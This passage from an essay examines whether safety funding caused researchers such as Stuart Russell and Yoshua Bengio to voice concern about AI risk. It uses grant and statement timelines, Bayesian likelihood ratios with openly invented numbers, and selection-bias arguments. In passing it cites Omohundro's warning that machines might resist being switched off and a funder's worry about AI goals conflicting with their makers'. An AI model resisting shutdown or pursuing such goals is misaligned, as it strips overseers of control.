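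A grant can also create ties. Open Philanthropy's case for supporting Bengio's group was partly that his students would be free to talk to its technical advisers and other grantees about which safety work to do. Co-authors and collaborators can connect one record to another. Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, two of the senior academics who joined Russell's centre in 2016, had won their own grants in the institute's 2015 round.

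### Where to look, and what will be missing

Funders' databases are the natural place to start. Open Philanthropy's table gives each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and a single date, but has no column for the researcher. Good Ventures has its own downloadable list, which includes award dates. Many grants appear in both lists, so comparing the lists catches errors like the one over Mila, but adding them together would count those grants twice.

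Grants can also be missed when a recipient is listed under more than one name. Open Philanthropy lists two grants, of $2.4 million and $237,931, under Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, and another, of $2 million over two years for safety research, under the institute's newer name, Mila. A grant's focus area can mislead too. Open Philanthropy filed the $237,931 grant under potential risks from advanced AI, but says the money went to a project on whether AI systems could be conscious and matter morally. That is not obviously a "relevant grant" for someone studying fear of extinction.

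Dimensions, a database that covers many funders, usually includes researchers' names and the start and end dates of projects. Its records depend on what each funder releases, and the European Commission, for example, withholds the names. Dimensions is most useful for finding a researcher's ordinary funding, since a safety grant may look large or trivial in comparison. Grant pages can also list a researcher's other funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy listed Russell's other support as roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust.

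American foundations and charities also report their grants in public annual tax filings. These are good evidence that a grant was paid, but they usually name the receiving organisation rather than the professor, and cover a whole financial year. For money from a donor-advised fund, the filing normally shows the charity that holds the account, not the donor who chose the recipient. Archived web pages preserve text that a funder has since removed, if somebody saved the page before the change.

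Acknowledgements in scientific papers fill the biggest gap in the other sources because they connect a named researcher to a named funder. But they appear late, sometimes years after the award, and seldom mention amounts. Authors may thank only the intermediary that paid them, or leave out money that supported their students or their centre rather than the paper.

### A blank record

The table below is for one researcher. An exact date goes in both date columns. "Searched, not found" is better than an empty cell, which could also mean that nobody looked.

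| Event | Earliest possible date | Latest possible date | Details (exact words, amount, people) | Source, and when its author wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last statement of unconcern | | | | |
| First raises the question | | | | |
| First calls it a distant possibility | | | | |
| First calls it serious | | | | |
| First calls for action | | | | |
| Later recollection of the change | | | | |
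| First funding programme open to her | | | | |
| First contact with a funder | | | | |
| First application | | | | |
| First award, with donors and intermediaries | | | | |
| First publication of the award | | | | |
| First payment | | | | |
| Renewal, refusal or end of funding | | | | |
| First tie to the network other than money | | | | |
| Databases, names and archives searched | | | | |

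## How far an order of events can shift a judgement

The order of events does not by itself explain them, though readers looking back over a completed record may be tempted to think it does. A grant that came before a statement of concern did not necessarily cause the concern, and money could still have influenced a statement that came before the grant.

### Why "after" does not mean "because of"

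The post hoc fallacy (*post hoc ergo propter hoc*) is to conclude that one event caused another merely because it came first. Aristotle, in the *Rhetoric*, thought politicians were especially fond of it. He gave the example of the orator Demades, who blamed Demosthenes' policy for all of Athens's troubles because war had followed it.

The order of two events can mislead when a third thing caused both. The mercury in a barometer often falls shortly before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this a common cause. It makes each of the two events more likely, which explains why they tend to occur together although neither produces the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) points out that when the pressure drops, a storm is just as likely whether or not the barometer works.

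In the dispute over AI risk, a common cause is an event that moves funded and unfunded people alike, such as a sudden advance in AI. Suppose a new model alarms both a donor, who hurries a grant through, and the professor who receives it, who calls the risk serious three months later. The grant came before her statement but didn't affect her view, and some of her unfunded colleagues probably changed their minds at about the same time.

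But knowing that such causes exist doesn't settle any particular case. Reichenbach imagined a theatre troupe whose two leading actors fall ill together more often than chance would predict, because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is bad one night in ten. Each actor has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10 per cent chance on others. When both are ill, the probability that the food was bad is about 88 per cent, but they may still have fallen ill separately. Similarly, showing that advances in AI usually move donors and researchers together would not show that an advance moved this professor.

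Economists had a similar argument in the 1960s. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had documented that changes in the American money supply tended to come before changes in national income. In *Money and Income* (1969), the Yale economist James Tobin compared two model economies, one in which money drove the business cycle and one in which money caused nothing. The timing in the second model looked more like money causing income than it did in the first, and it matched what Friedman and Schwartz had found. Tobin told a conference that year that timing is "no evidence about causation whatsoever". According to Tobin, Friedman replied that he knew better than to think it was.

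Tobin also argued that the central bank had been supplying money in response to the economy, and that this largely explained the close association between money and income. Grantmakers can likewise respond to researchers. A grantmaker that is good at spotting researchers who are coming to share its view will fund many of them shortly before they state that view publicly. Its grants would then precede their statements without causing any of them.

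But Tobin's own exercise shows that "no evidence whatsoever" is too strong. He treated the timing as evidence against Friedman's theory because the theory, as he modelled it, predicted a different pattern from the one observed. Timing is evidence whenever rival explanations predict different timings, and it is strong evidence when the predictions are far apart.

Hoover observes in *The causal direction between money and prices* that Tobin and Friedman both seem to have thought of causation in terms of control rather than which event came first. The funding test is also about control, since it depends on whether the researcher would have been unconcerned if the money had been withheld. The dates of grants and statements can't settle that directly, but they can make one answer more probable than another.

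### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much evidence should change our confidence in an explanation. It uses the prior probability, which is how probable the explanation was before we saw the evidence, and the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates the rule with American deaths in the year 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million people died, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died that year were about 1 to 114. Now suppose we learn that this person was at least 75 years old. That was true of 57 per cent of the people who died and about 5.6 per cent of the people who lived. The first figure is roughly ten times the second, and this number is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is under one explanation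 than under another. To update the odds, we multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The person's age raises the odds of death from 1:114 to about 1:11, or a probability of 8 per cent. Age is therefore strong evidence of death, but the person still very probably lived. Anyone who looks only at the likelihood ratio and ignores the prior will greatly overestimate the chance of death.

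With three or more explanations, we multiply each one's prior probability by its likelihood and divide by the total, so that the results add up to one. For an explanation H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(H | E) means the probability of H given E, and P(E) is the total of the products for all the explanations.

### A professor with a grant and a concern

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a professor is concerned about catastrophic risk from AI and holds a grant from a safety funder. Before looking at the dates, we think it 70 per cent probable that her concern arose without the money, 20 per cent that the grant produced it, and 10 per cent that the prospect of a grant did. We then estimate, for each explanation, how often the record would show that she stated her concern before she received the grant, leaving out records whose order is unknown.

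| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of a statement-first record | Result if statement-first | Result if grant-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her concern arose without the money | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| The grant produced it | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.56 |
| The prospect of a grant produced it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The 0.80 is based on the assumption that most people who are concerned for their own reasons say so before a safety funder pays them. The other 20% speak later, or become concerned after the grant for unrelated reasons. The 0.05 would be zero if the records were perfect, because a grant can't produce a concern that already exists, but databases omit old grants and web pages carry wrong dates. The 0.90 is high because someone who speaks in the hope of money will usually speak before it arrives.

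For a statement-first record, the three products are 0.56, 0.01 and 0.09. They total 0.66, and 0.56 divided by 0.66 is about 0.85. For a grant-first record, each likelihood is one minus its statement-first value, which gives 0.20, 0.95 and 0.10. The products are then 0.14, 0.19 and 0.01, which total 0.34.

If the record puts her statement before the grant, the probability that the grant changed her mind falls from one in five to about one in 66. Political scientists who study single cases call this kind of check a hoop test, as Bennett (2014) explains in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*. An explanation must pass the test to remain plausible, but passing doesn't prove it true.

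The same record barely changes the probability of anticipation, which rises from 0.10 to 0.14 because eliminating one explanation leaves more probability for the others. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend treating testimony as evidence that somebody said something, rather than as the fact itself. The record shows that the professor said she was worried, which a professor hoping for a grant would also have said.

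A record in which the grant came first raises the probability that the grant produced her concern from 0.20 to 0.56. That increase is large enough that a reader who had given the money little thought should now take it seriously. But 0.56 is only slightly better than even, and there is still a 0.41 probability that she would have been concerned without the grant.

Defenders can easily claim too much for an early statement. Critics say both that grants change minds and that people speak in order to get grants. Considering only the first accusation, an early statement is 16 times as probable if the professor's concern arose without the money as it is if the grant produced it (0.80 divided by 0.05). But if we combine the two accusations into one explanation, "money was responsible", and weight each by its prior, the probability that the statement would come before the grant is one in three under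 that explanation. The likelihood ratio in favour of independence from funding is then only 2.4.

Fairfield and Charman warn against vague rival hypotheses of this kind. They imagine that police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger to A, the glove is surprising unless A is guilty. If the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, the glove is much weaker evidence against A. We can't assign the glove a definite probability under "someone other than A did it" until we know who else might have done it, and "her concern was not independent" has the same problem.

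Fairfield and Charman also suggest measuring likelihood ratios in decibels, as engineers measure sound, with 10 decibels for each factor of ten. The statement-first record favours a concern that would have existed without the money over one that the grant produced by 12 decibels. The grant-first record favours a concern that the grant produced by about 7. Both are noticeable, but Fairfield and Charman would call evidence decisive only at around 30 decibels, or a thousand to one. The statement-first record differs by half a decibel between a concern that would have existed without the money and one stated in anticipation of a grant. The statistician I. J. Good, whose scale they borrow, thought that people could not reliably judge differences smaller than one decibel.

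Collecting more early quotations doesn't help much. If the professor warned about AI in 2013, she was likely to do so again in 2014, whatever first moved her. The second warning may guard against a mistake about the first, but it does not multiply the odds by another 16. Under Fairfield and Charman's rule, each new item counts only for what it adds to the items already included.

### How often do funders back people who have not yet spoken?

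The most questionable number in the example is the 0.20 for grant-first records among people whose concern arose without the money. It depends largely on how funders choose. A funder that supports only people who have already sounded the alarm will leave almost no such records. One that pays for promising technical work, whatever the researcher has said about catastrophe, will leave many. Changing this input alone gives very different readings of the same grant-first record:

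| Probability of a grant-first record if her concern arose without the money | Arose without the money | Grant produced it | Prospect produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

Given a grant-first record, the two main explanations are equally probable when the input is about 0.27. Above that, the professor's concern is more likely to have arisen without the money than because of it. A critic and a defender who accept the same dates and priors can therefore reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about the funder's habits. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round included researchers who described their projects without mentioning extinction, which suggests a fairly high input for that funder but is far from enough to estimate it.

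If the statement came first, the probability that her concern arose without the money varies much less, from 0.87 to 0.78 over the same range of inputs.

### Counting the grantees who never became concerned

The example began with somebody who was both concerned and funded, as the public argument usually does. Nobody who studies only such people can work out how often grants produce concern.

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) describes the same mistake in research on economic growth. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing countries, typically Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and noticed that all of them tightly controlled their workers. Many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy to grow. Geddes rated a much larger set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, on labour repression,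 from 1 for free unions to 4 for the harshest control. The relationship disappeared, because slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often. She added that so simple a test couldn't prove the theory false, but it did show that the original cases had never supported it.

The funded researchers who never became concerned are the equivalent of the slow-growing countries. Suppose a funder supports 100 researchers who have never voiced any worry about catastrophe, and five years later 12 of them have called the risk serious. A critic who starts from concerned grantees finds 12 records in which the grant came first, which looks like a pattern, and never hears of the other 88. If 10 of 100 similar researchers without grants also became concerned over the same five years, the grants account for about 2 of the 12 conversions. If only 2 of the unfunded researchers did, the grants account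 for about 10. The critic's 12 records could be identical in both cases, including their dates.

Without the 88, the critic has a number of conversions but no rate to compare. If the funder had supported 1,000 people and the same 12 had become concerned, its grantees would have been less likely to become concerned than the unfunded group. (The comparison also assumes that the two groups were alike to begin with, which is false if the funder picked people who were already leaning towards concern.) Defenders make a similar mistake when they choose their examples from researchers famous for having warned early.

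A longer list of names can mislead in the other direction. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* explains that if both the supposed cause and the effect influence who gets into a sample, the sample can show a connection that doesn't exist in the general population. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes the classic case, Berkson's bias. Among hospital patients, two unrelated risk factors can seem to exclude each other because either one may have put a patient in the hospital.

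Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers, 100 hold safety grants and 100 are concerned about AI risk. The two are unrelated, so 10 researchers are both funded and concerned. A journalist lists the 190 who are funded, concerned or both. On this list, only 10 of the 100 grantees are concerned, while all 90 people without grants are. A reader who knew nothing about the other 810 researchers might conclude that safety grants make people less concerned.

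### Are the numbers only guesses?

An obvious objection is that these numbers are made up. No one has measured how often the prospect of a grant leads a computer scientist to announce a fear of extinction. "About 0.015" sounds like a finding, but the most anyone can justify saying is "very unlikely".

Fairfield and Charman advocate the method but concede most of this. They write that assigning numbers to historical evidence is partly arbitrary and may hide ambiguity behind "false precision". Giving a range instead of a single number only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. The method is also laborious. Their full analysis of one Chilean tax reform, with six pieces of evidence, was longer than the article in which Fairfield had first explained that reform and three other cases.

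They reply that the numbers are most useful when people disagree, because they show where the disagreement is. Two readers may differ over the prior probabilities, over how probable the evidence is under each explanation, or over background facts such as a witness's motives. An ordinary argument about whether somebody was "bought" mixes these together. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* similarly separates three questions about a patient who tests positive for a disease: whether the result is evidence of the disease, how confident the patient should be of having it, and whether to treat it. A likelihood ratio answers only the first question, so people with very different priors can agree on it.

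Suppose a more suspicious reader accepts every likelihood in the professor's case but sees no reason to favour any of the three explanations, so she gives each a prior probability of one third. This is one of the options Fairfield and Charman recommend. After a statement-first record, she gives a probability of 0.46 to a concern that arose without the money, 0.03 to one that the grant produced, and 0.51 to one that the prospect of a grant produced. The first reader was 85 per cent confident, after the same early lecture, that the concern was independent of funding.

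Both readers have done the arithmetic correctly, and both think it very unlikely that the grant itself changed the professor's mind. They disagree because they had different views, before they saw the record, of how plausible it was that the hope of funding had influenced her. They should find out whether there was any funding to hope for when she gave the lecture, rather than argue about the lecture.

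## When a grant follows a statement, and whether it was expected

In August 2013 Stuart Russell told an audience of AI researchers that success in their field might be the last event in human history. He won his first known safety grant almost two years later. Enough documents survive to check whether there was any grant money he could have hoped for when he spoke.

### From the textbook to the warnings

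Russell became a professor at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, now a standard textbook, whose first edition (1995) ended with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traces the question to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The textbook section mentioned possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion, so it is level 1 on the four-level scale for statements.

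In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell called his 1994 view of AI "fairly balanced". He expected enormous benefits but thought that success might also cause massive unemployment. He also saw that people could have trouble controlling machines smarter than themselves, though he didn't understand well why control would fail. He admitted that he had not thought much about control early on, and called his younger self a techno-optimist. This recollection deserves some trust because Russell now gets credit for foresight and has little reason to invent a past in which he gave control little thought.

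By his own account he changed his mind over the next two decades, mostly near the end. He recalls that when the third edition of the textbook came out in 2010, many people had begun to think that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were mostly outside the field. By 2013 he was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. The same chapter dates the dramatic advances of deep learning from about 2011, so technical progress may have moved him, though he doesn't make that connection there. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that while listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris Metro, he realised that AI ought to improve human experience but doesn't know what good experience is. That story explains his proposed solution better than it explains his alarm. These are all later recollections. The dated documents show only that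 he changed his mind between the mild textbook section of 1995 and the conference of August 2013.

The conference was IJCAI, the main international gathering of AI researchers, held that year in Beijing. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), an Oxford group that studied threats to human survival, announced that Russell would moderate a panel there on 9 August called "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?" Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist on the panel, put everyone's slides online later that month (Bryson 2013, *IJCAI 2013 Panel*). In his slides, *The Future of AI*, Russell wrote that success in AI would be the biggest event in history and might also be the last. He then asked what the worst case was and what researchers should do now. The opening slide thanks the field's journal, *Artificial Intelligence*, for funding the panel, so the mainstream of the profession paid for his earliest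 known warning.

These slides seem to fit level 3, since someone who asks what "we" should do now has presumably decided that the danger deserves attention now. A strict coder would put them at level 1 because they end in questions.

Russell remembers a later start. In *Human Compatible* he says he first tried out his ideas in public in November 2013, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including an asteroid impact or other catastrophe that kills everyone and a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest. He compared its arrival to that of the aliens, for which people would prepare frantically, and called the actual response to AI "underwhelming". This puts the talk at level 3. He also quotes the line about the last event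 in human history from this talk, though he had shown it to colleagues in Beijing three months earlier. Perhaps he doesn't count a professional conference as public. His account dates his concern slightly later than the documents do, whereas someone improving his own story would be expected to date it earlier.

Russell's best-known early statement is an article he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It appeared in the Huffington Post on 19 April 2014, in response to the film *Transcendence*, in which anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor. In The Independent's version, *Stephen Hawking*, they warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history", say that little serious research addresses the danger, and urge everyone to ask what they can do now to avoid the risks. It would be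 reasonable to code this as level 3, or as level 4 if one agrees with Moss (2014), who announced it on a Cambridge University page as a call for more research. All four share responsibility for the wording, but Russell says that the sentence about the biggest event in human history came from his Dulwich talk. He adds that after the article he was "publicly committed" to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

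His statements then became more demanding. By 8 December 2014 he was urging researchers to rethink the goals of their work, according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. He conceded that nobody had proved AI would end the world, but said a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance of it was enough. On 15 May 2015 he gave a lecture at Cambridge in which he would argue for "a fundamental reorientation of the field", according to the abstract in CRASSH's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015). Both statements are level 4.

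The Future of Life Institute announced Russell's award of $342,727 on 1 July 2015, and Open Philanthropy made its grant for his Berkeley centre in August 2016. The table gives the rounded lags and includes 22 January 2015, the day the institute opened its call for proposals.

| Statement | Strength | Time before the call | Time before the first award | Time before the Berkeley grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
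| Textbook section, 1995 | 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 21 years |
| IJCAI slides, 9 August 2013 | 1 or 3 | 17 months | 23 months | 3 years |
| Dulwich talk, November 2013 | 3 | 14 months | 20 months | 33 months |
| Article, 19 April 2014 | 3 or 4 | 9 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Call to rethink research goals, by 8 December 2014 | 4 | 6 weeks | 7 months | 20 months |
| Cambridge lecture, 15 May 2015 | 4 | None: the call was already open | 7 weeks | 15 months |

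Russell's campaign against autonomous weapons should be recorded separately, because a person could be seriously worried about such weapons without expecting any machine to escape human control. Time reports that he became a vocal advocate of a ban after Human Rights Watch emailed him in 2013. He fears that someone could cheaply produce swarms of these weapons and use them to target people by skin colour or politics.

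### The Berkeley grant

The 2016 grant provided $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence under Russell's direction. It was 16 times the size of his award from the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy listed three other sources of funding for him, the largest being the Leverhulme Trust, and the new grant was more than two and a half times their combined total of about $2.12 million.

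Even so, the grant covered only part of what Russell had in mind. It averaged $1.1 million a year, whereas he thought the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Most of his existing funds were already committed or soon would be, so he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result, partly because competition for those grants was strong, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide much for the centre in the near future. It thought there was an even chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

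Open Philanthropy published its reasons for choosing Russell. It considered him "more focused" on reducing the risks it cared about than any comparably senior, mainstream academic it knew of. It also thought he was a good communicator with a good reputation in the field. His concern was therefore one of the reasons for the grant, and the dates are consistent with that. A funder's published reasons are partly a justification, but Russell had shown this focus in public for three years.

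A sceptic's best evidence is that Open Philanthropy and Russell had discussed a grant before their concrete talks in 2016. Those earlier discussions are undated, so some could have taken place while he was still making the statements in the table.

### What the dates rule out

Neither grant can have produced Russell's concern. Even if a strict coder rejects the Beijing slides and distrusts his account of Dulwich, his April 2014 article came 14 months before the first award. Only an earlier, unnoticed safety grant could change this, and it would have to predate August 2013 to put the whole record in doubt.

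It is much less clear whether Russell got the concern from the network. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute was on the Beijing panel. Russell was on CSER's advisory board by February 2014, and Hawking and Tegmark were on it by that May. The article named four institutes as exceptions to the general neglect: CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. CSER promoted the article as the work of its advisers, and the Future of Humanity Institute noted that the article cited the institute's work. By December 2014, at least, Russell was drawing on other people's arguments about the danger. That month he singled out those of Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had warned that machines with ordinary goals might resist being switched off.

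But Russell also had older sources. He had been asking since the 1990s what would happen if AI research succeeded, and his Beijing slides quote the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. None of the donors discussed here was active then. Russell influenced the funders too. In its 2015 call, the Future of Life Institute warned that human-level AI might be the last event in history, which is nearly what Russell had put on a slide 17 months earlier. The wording probably reached the institute through the article he wrote with Tegmark. So Russell belonged to the network by 2014 and had helped supply its language, but the surviving documents don't establish how much of his alarm he first learned from it.

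### Speaking in the hope of a grant

Anticipation, in which a researcher voices or adopts a concern because she expects money for it, needn't involve lying. A professor may have several sincere worries about AI and give her public lectures on the one that donors have started asking about. She may also talk herself into a convenient belief. As the earlier calculation showed, a statement made before a grant is almost no evidence against anticipation, because someone who hopes for money has to speak before it arrives.

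Four kinds of evidence can show more reliably than the order of grants and statements whether a researcher's concern was independent: whether the money existed when the researcher spoke, whether the funder had shown any interest, what the researcher lost by speaking, and whether rejected applicants remain concerned.

In August 2013 a Berkeley professor had little grant money to hope for. A few small institutes evidently had funding, but they did not run large open competitions for academics. Open Philanthropy's future head had already declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and did not share the concern about AI risk until 2015. *Making a Difference* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's annual report, describes the institute's grant competition that year as the first global research programme aimed at keeping AI beneficial. The institute had an interest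 in saying it was first, but Francesca Rossi, a grantee who was then president of IJCAI, also told Kumar that the competition filled a gap in international funding.

Russell might have guessed in 2013 that rich people would one day pay for this research, but he would have had to foresee Musk's gift 17 months ahead. Acting on that guess would also have been an odd way to seek money when companies were starting to compete for AI experts, who by 2019, he writes, could earn salaries in the millions. Still, a professor may want a research centre more than a salary, and the industry wasn't offering him one.

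By December 2014 it had become easier to guess that grants would follow. The Future of Life Institute was planning the Puerto Rico conference, and its call for proposals opened six weeks after CSER published Russell's warning. He lectured in Cambridge the next May, two days before full proposals were due for a round in which he won a grant, so the lecture is no evidence that he didn't expect one.

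**Had the funder shown interest?** Russell had no known contact with a safety funder before the Beijing panel, but he did before the Huffington Post article. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records a talk with Alexander Berger, a GiveWell analyst, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student. GiveWell was then creating Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures. A grantmaker that asks a professor for his views on AI has shown interest, even if no one mentions a grant. The Huffington Post published the article 50 days after the conversation, so the article alone does not prove that Russell spoke before any funder approached him. The less famous Beijing slides came more than six months before the conversation.

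Tegmark's connection to Russell is a further complication. Fourteen months after the article appeared, the institute Tegmark led gave Russell the largest project grant of its first round. CSER's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* shows that Russell was on the institute's scientific advisory board by then, so he was well placed to hear of money early and, perhaps, to win it. But in April 2014 the institute had not yet received Musk's $10 million, so Russell's friendship with Tegmark began before the institute had much money to give.

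**What did Russell risk by speaking?** A statement that puts a career at risk is good evidence of sincerity, unless the speaker expects a larger reward. Russell didn't risk much in Beijing. He held an endowed chair and had co-written the textbook that much of his audience had studied. The subject wasn't forbidden, either. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, had convened leading researchers in 2008 to think about AI's long-term effects on society. A former president of the association, Henry Kautz, sat on Russell's own panel.

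He lost some standing among his colleagues. In his 2015 abstract he noted that some mainstream researchers dismissed such concerns, and two years later he was still asking why so many avoided the question. In *Human Compatible* he also says that the field was wrong to define machine intelligence as success in achieving given objectives, though he had built some of his best-known research on that idea. But the book came out after the grants, and a scientist who says his field needs new foundations may gain as much attention as he loses.

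His campaign against autonomous weapons is perhaps better evidence that his concern was independent. He pressed for a ban while armed forces were considering these weapons, and in 2016 he had funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. If he had been fitting his opinions to his funders, he would probably have chosen a different cause, although DARPA may not mind what its grantees say in public.

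If many researchers who had voiced alarm fell silent after losing a grant competition, that would suggest the prospect of money had partly motivated them. If they kept speaking, that prospect would look less important. Russell has no known rejection from a safety funder, so this test doesn't apply directly to him. The closest comparison is the 23 months between Beijing and his first award. He kept speaking throughout that period and asked for more each time, but the signs that money might come were also growing, so his persistence is weaker evidence than a rejected applicant's would be.

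The prospect of a grant is unlikely to explain what Russell said in August 2013. It may explain part of what he said afterwards, but his later statements mostly repeat or strengthen a view he had already expressed. Even if he made some of them with a funder in mind, that could explain how often or how forcefully he spoke, but not his original belief.

### Two open calls, ten years apart

The Future of Life Institute's competition followed a public statement by researchers. Leading academics and research heads at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the institute's letter of January 2015. Musk then gave his reason for donating: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said that he agreed with them and was committing $10 million. People who had already spoken by then had therefore done so before both the gift and the competition. Musk had already been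 voicing his own worry, but his remark suggests that the researchers' agreement persuaded him to act on it.

The applicants, by contrast, came forward after the money was on offer, when nearly 300 researchers and groups asked for $105 million, about 15 times what the institute awarded. Some had probably long wanted to study the subject but couldn't get funding, as Rossi's remark about a gap implies, and others probably became interested in safety when they saw the budget. Only what each applicant had said before 22 January 2015 could show which group they belonged to.

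Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) did not require applicants to have any prior concern about AI risk. It invited both experts and people who had "barely thought about" the topics. It listed 21 research areas and starred the funder's favourites. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the proposals were good. Applicants needed only 300 words to begin and would normally hear back within two weeks. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing to a new professor's laboratory.

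Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its own motivations, which included the possibility that AI systems could develop goals that conflict with those of their makers. That gave even a researcher who had never considered this danger a clear incentive to write a paragraph about it, so the paragraph would be poor evidence of what she believed.

So wide an invitation also has an innocent explanation. Open Philanthropy wanted technical work, such as better methods for detecting when a language model misbehaves, and a good engineer can do that without fearing for humanity. It described the danger as speculative and the reasons to expect it as plausible but inconclusive. The call did not require applicants to express alarm publicly. If some of them later came to share the worry, the research they read may have persuaded them, rather than the hope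 of a grant. In that case, money would have led them to the evidence, and how much their concern should count would depend on that evidence.

### How much there was to hope for, year by year

The publicly available figures don't form a consistent annual series. They cover different funders, some are awards and others payments, and the 2024 figure is inferred from a comparison with climate philanthropy. They are still good enough to show how the funding prospects of a newly concerned researcher have changed.

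| Year | Known money for AI safety | Rough annual amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | Support for a few small institutes | No reliable figure |
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute awarded $7.1 million, mostly for payment in later years | About $2.6 million paid to its grantees |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy's $5.56 million for Berkeley, over five years | $1.1 million from this grant |
| 2016–2023 | More than $270 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research | $34 million on average |
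| 2024 | All AI safety philanthropy | $450–750 million |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy's call for technical research | $40 million from this call, in five months |
| 2026 | Pledges by Anthropic's co-founders, worth $37.8 billion in February, for all causes | No reliable figure |

The jump between 2023 and 2024 is partly artificial, because the earlier figure covers one funder's research grants and the later one covers giving by all funders. An average also hides growth within the period. But the contrast with 2013 doesn't depend on these details. At the planned rate of $8 million a month, Open Philanthropy's single call would have distributed more each month than the Future of Life Institute awarded in its first round. The call also directed applicants to other sources, including the British government's AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by a former head of Google.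 Much of the money pledged for 2026 may go to other causes, but researchers can hope for some of it long before it is paid.

Suppose that a computer vision researcher first calls the danger serious in March 2025. Several funders have money and are openly looking for people like her. She risks little by speaking because Russell, Bengio, Hinton and many others have already said the same. If she applies for a grant and wins it, that application won't show whether she would have kept her view after a rejection. None of the evidence that makes it unlikely that Russell expected a grant in 2013 exists in her case, even if she has never thought about grants.

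This makes anticipation harder to rule out, but it doesn't make it likely. AI systems also improved enormously between 2013 and 2025, so a sincere researcher had more reason to change her mind over the same period that funding grew. And philanthropic grants weren't the obvious choice for someone mainly interested in money, because AI companies paid so well. Her public lectures from that spring would fit either explanation. A private message to a friend, sent before she had looked at any call for proposals, would be better evidence, because she could not have expected a funder to read it.

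## When a grant comes before the concern

Yoshua Bengio accepted money for AI safety research in 2017 and began to warn in 2023 that AI could escape human control. The grant came first, unlike in Russell's case. Critics have few better examples of an eminent researcher whose alarm followed a grant, yet defenders count Bengio among the experts whose concern is independent.

### What he said, and when

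Bengio has studied neural networks since the mid-1980s. In autumn 2023, he told the journalist Garrison Lovely that he had first encountered the idea of AI threatening humanity about a decade earlier. Lovely published the interview in Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*.

The forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* quotes his answers to another interviewer in 2016. He thought people ought to be discussing AI's risks, but in the foreseeable future he worried more about misuse than about "computers taking over the world". His examples were military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He also doubted that a machine could rapidly improve itself, because machine learning was slow and required millions of examples. On the four-level scale this is roughly level 2. The collective response he wanted society to prepare was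 to misuse and unemployment, so a coder who rated that remark level 4 would date his alarm about seven years too early.

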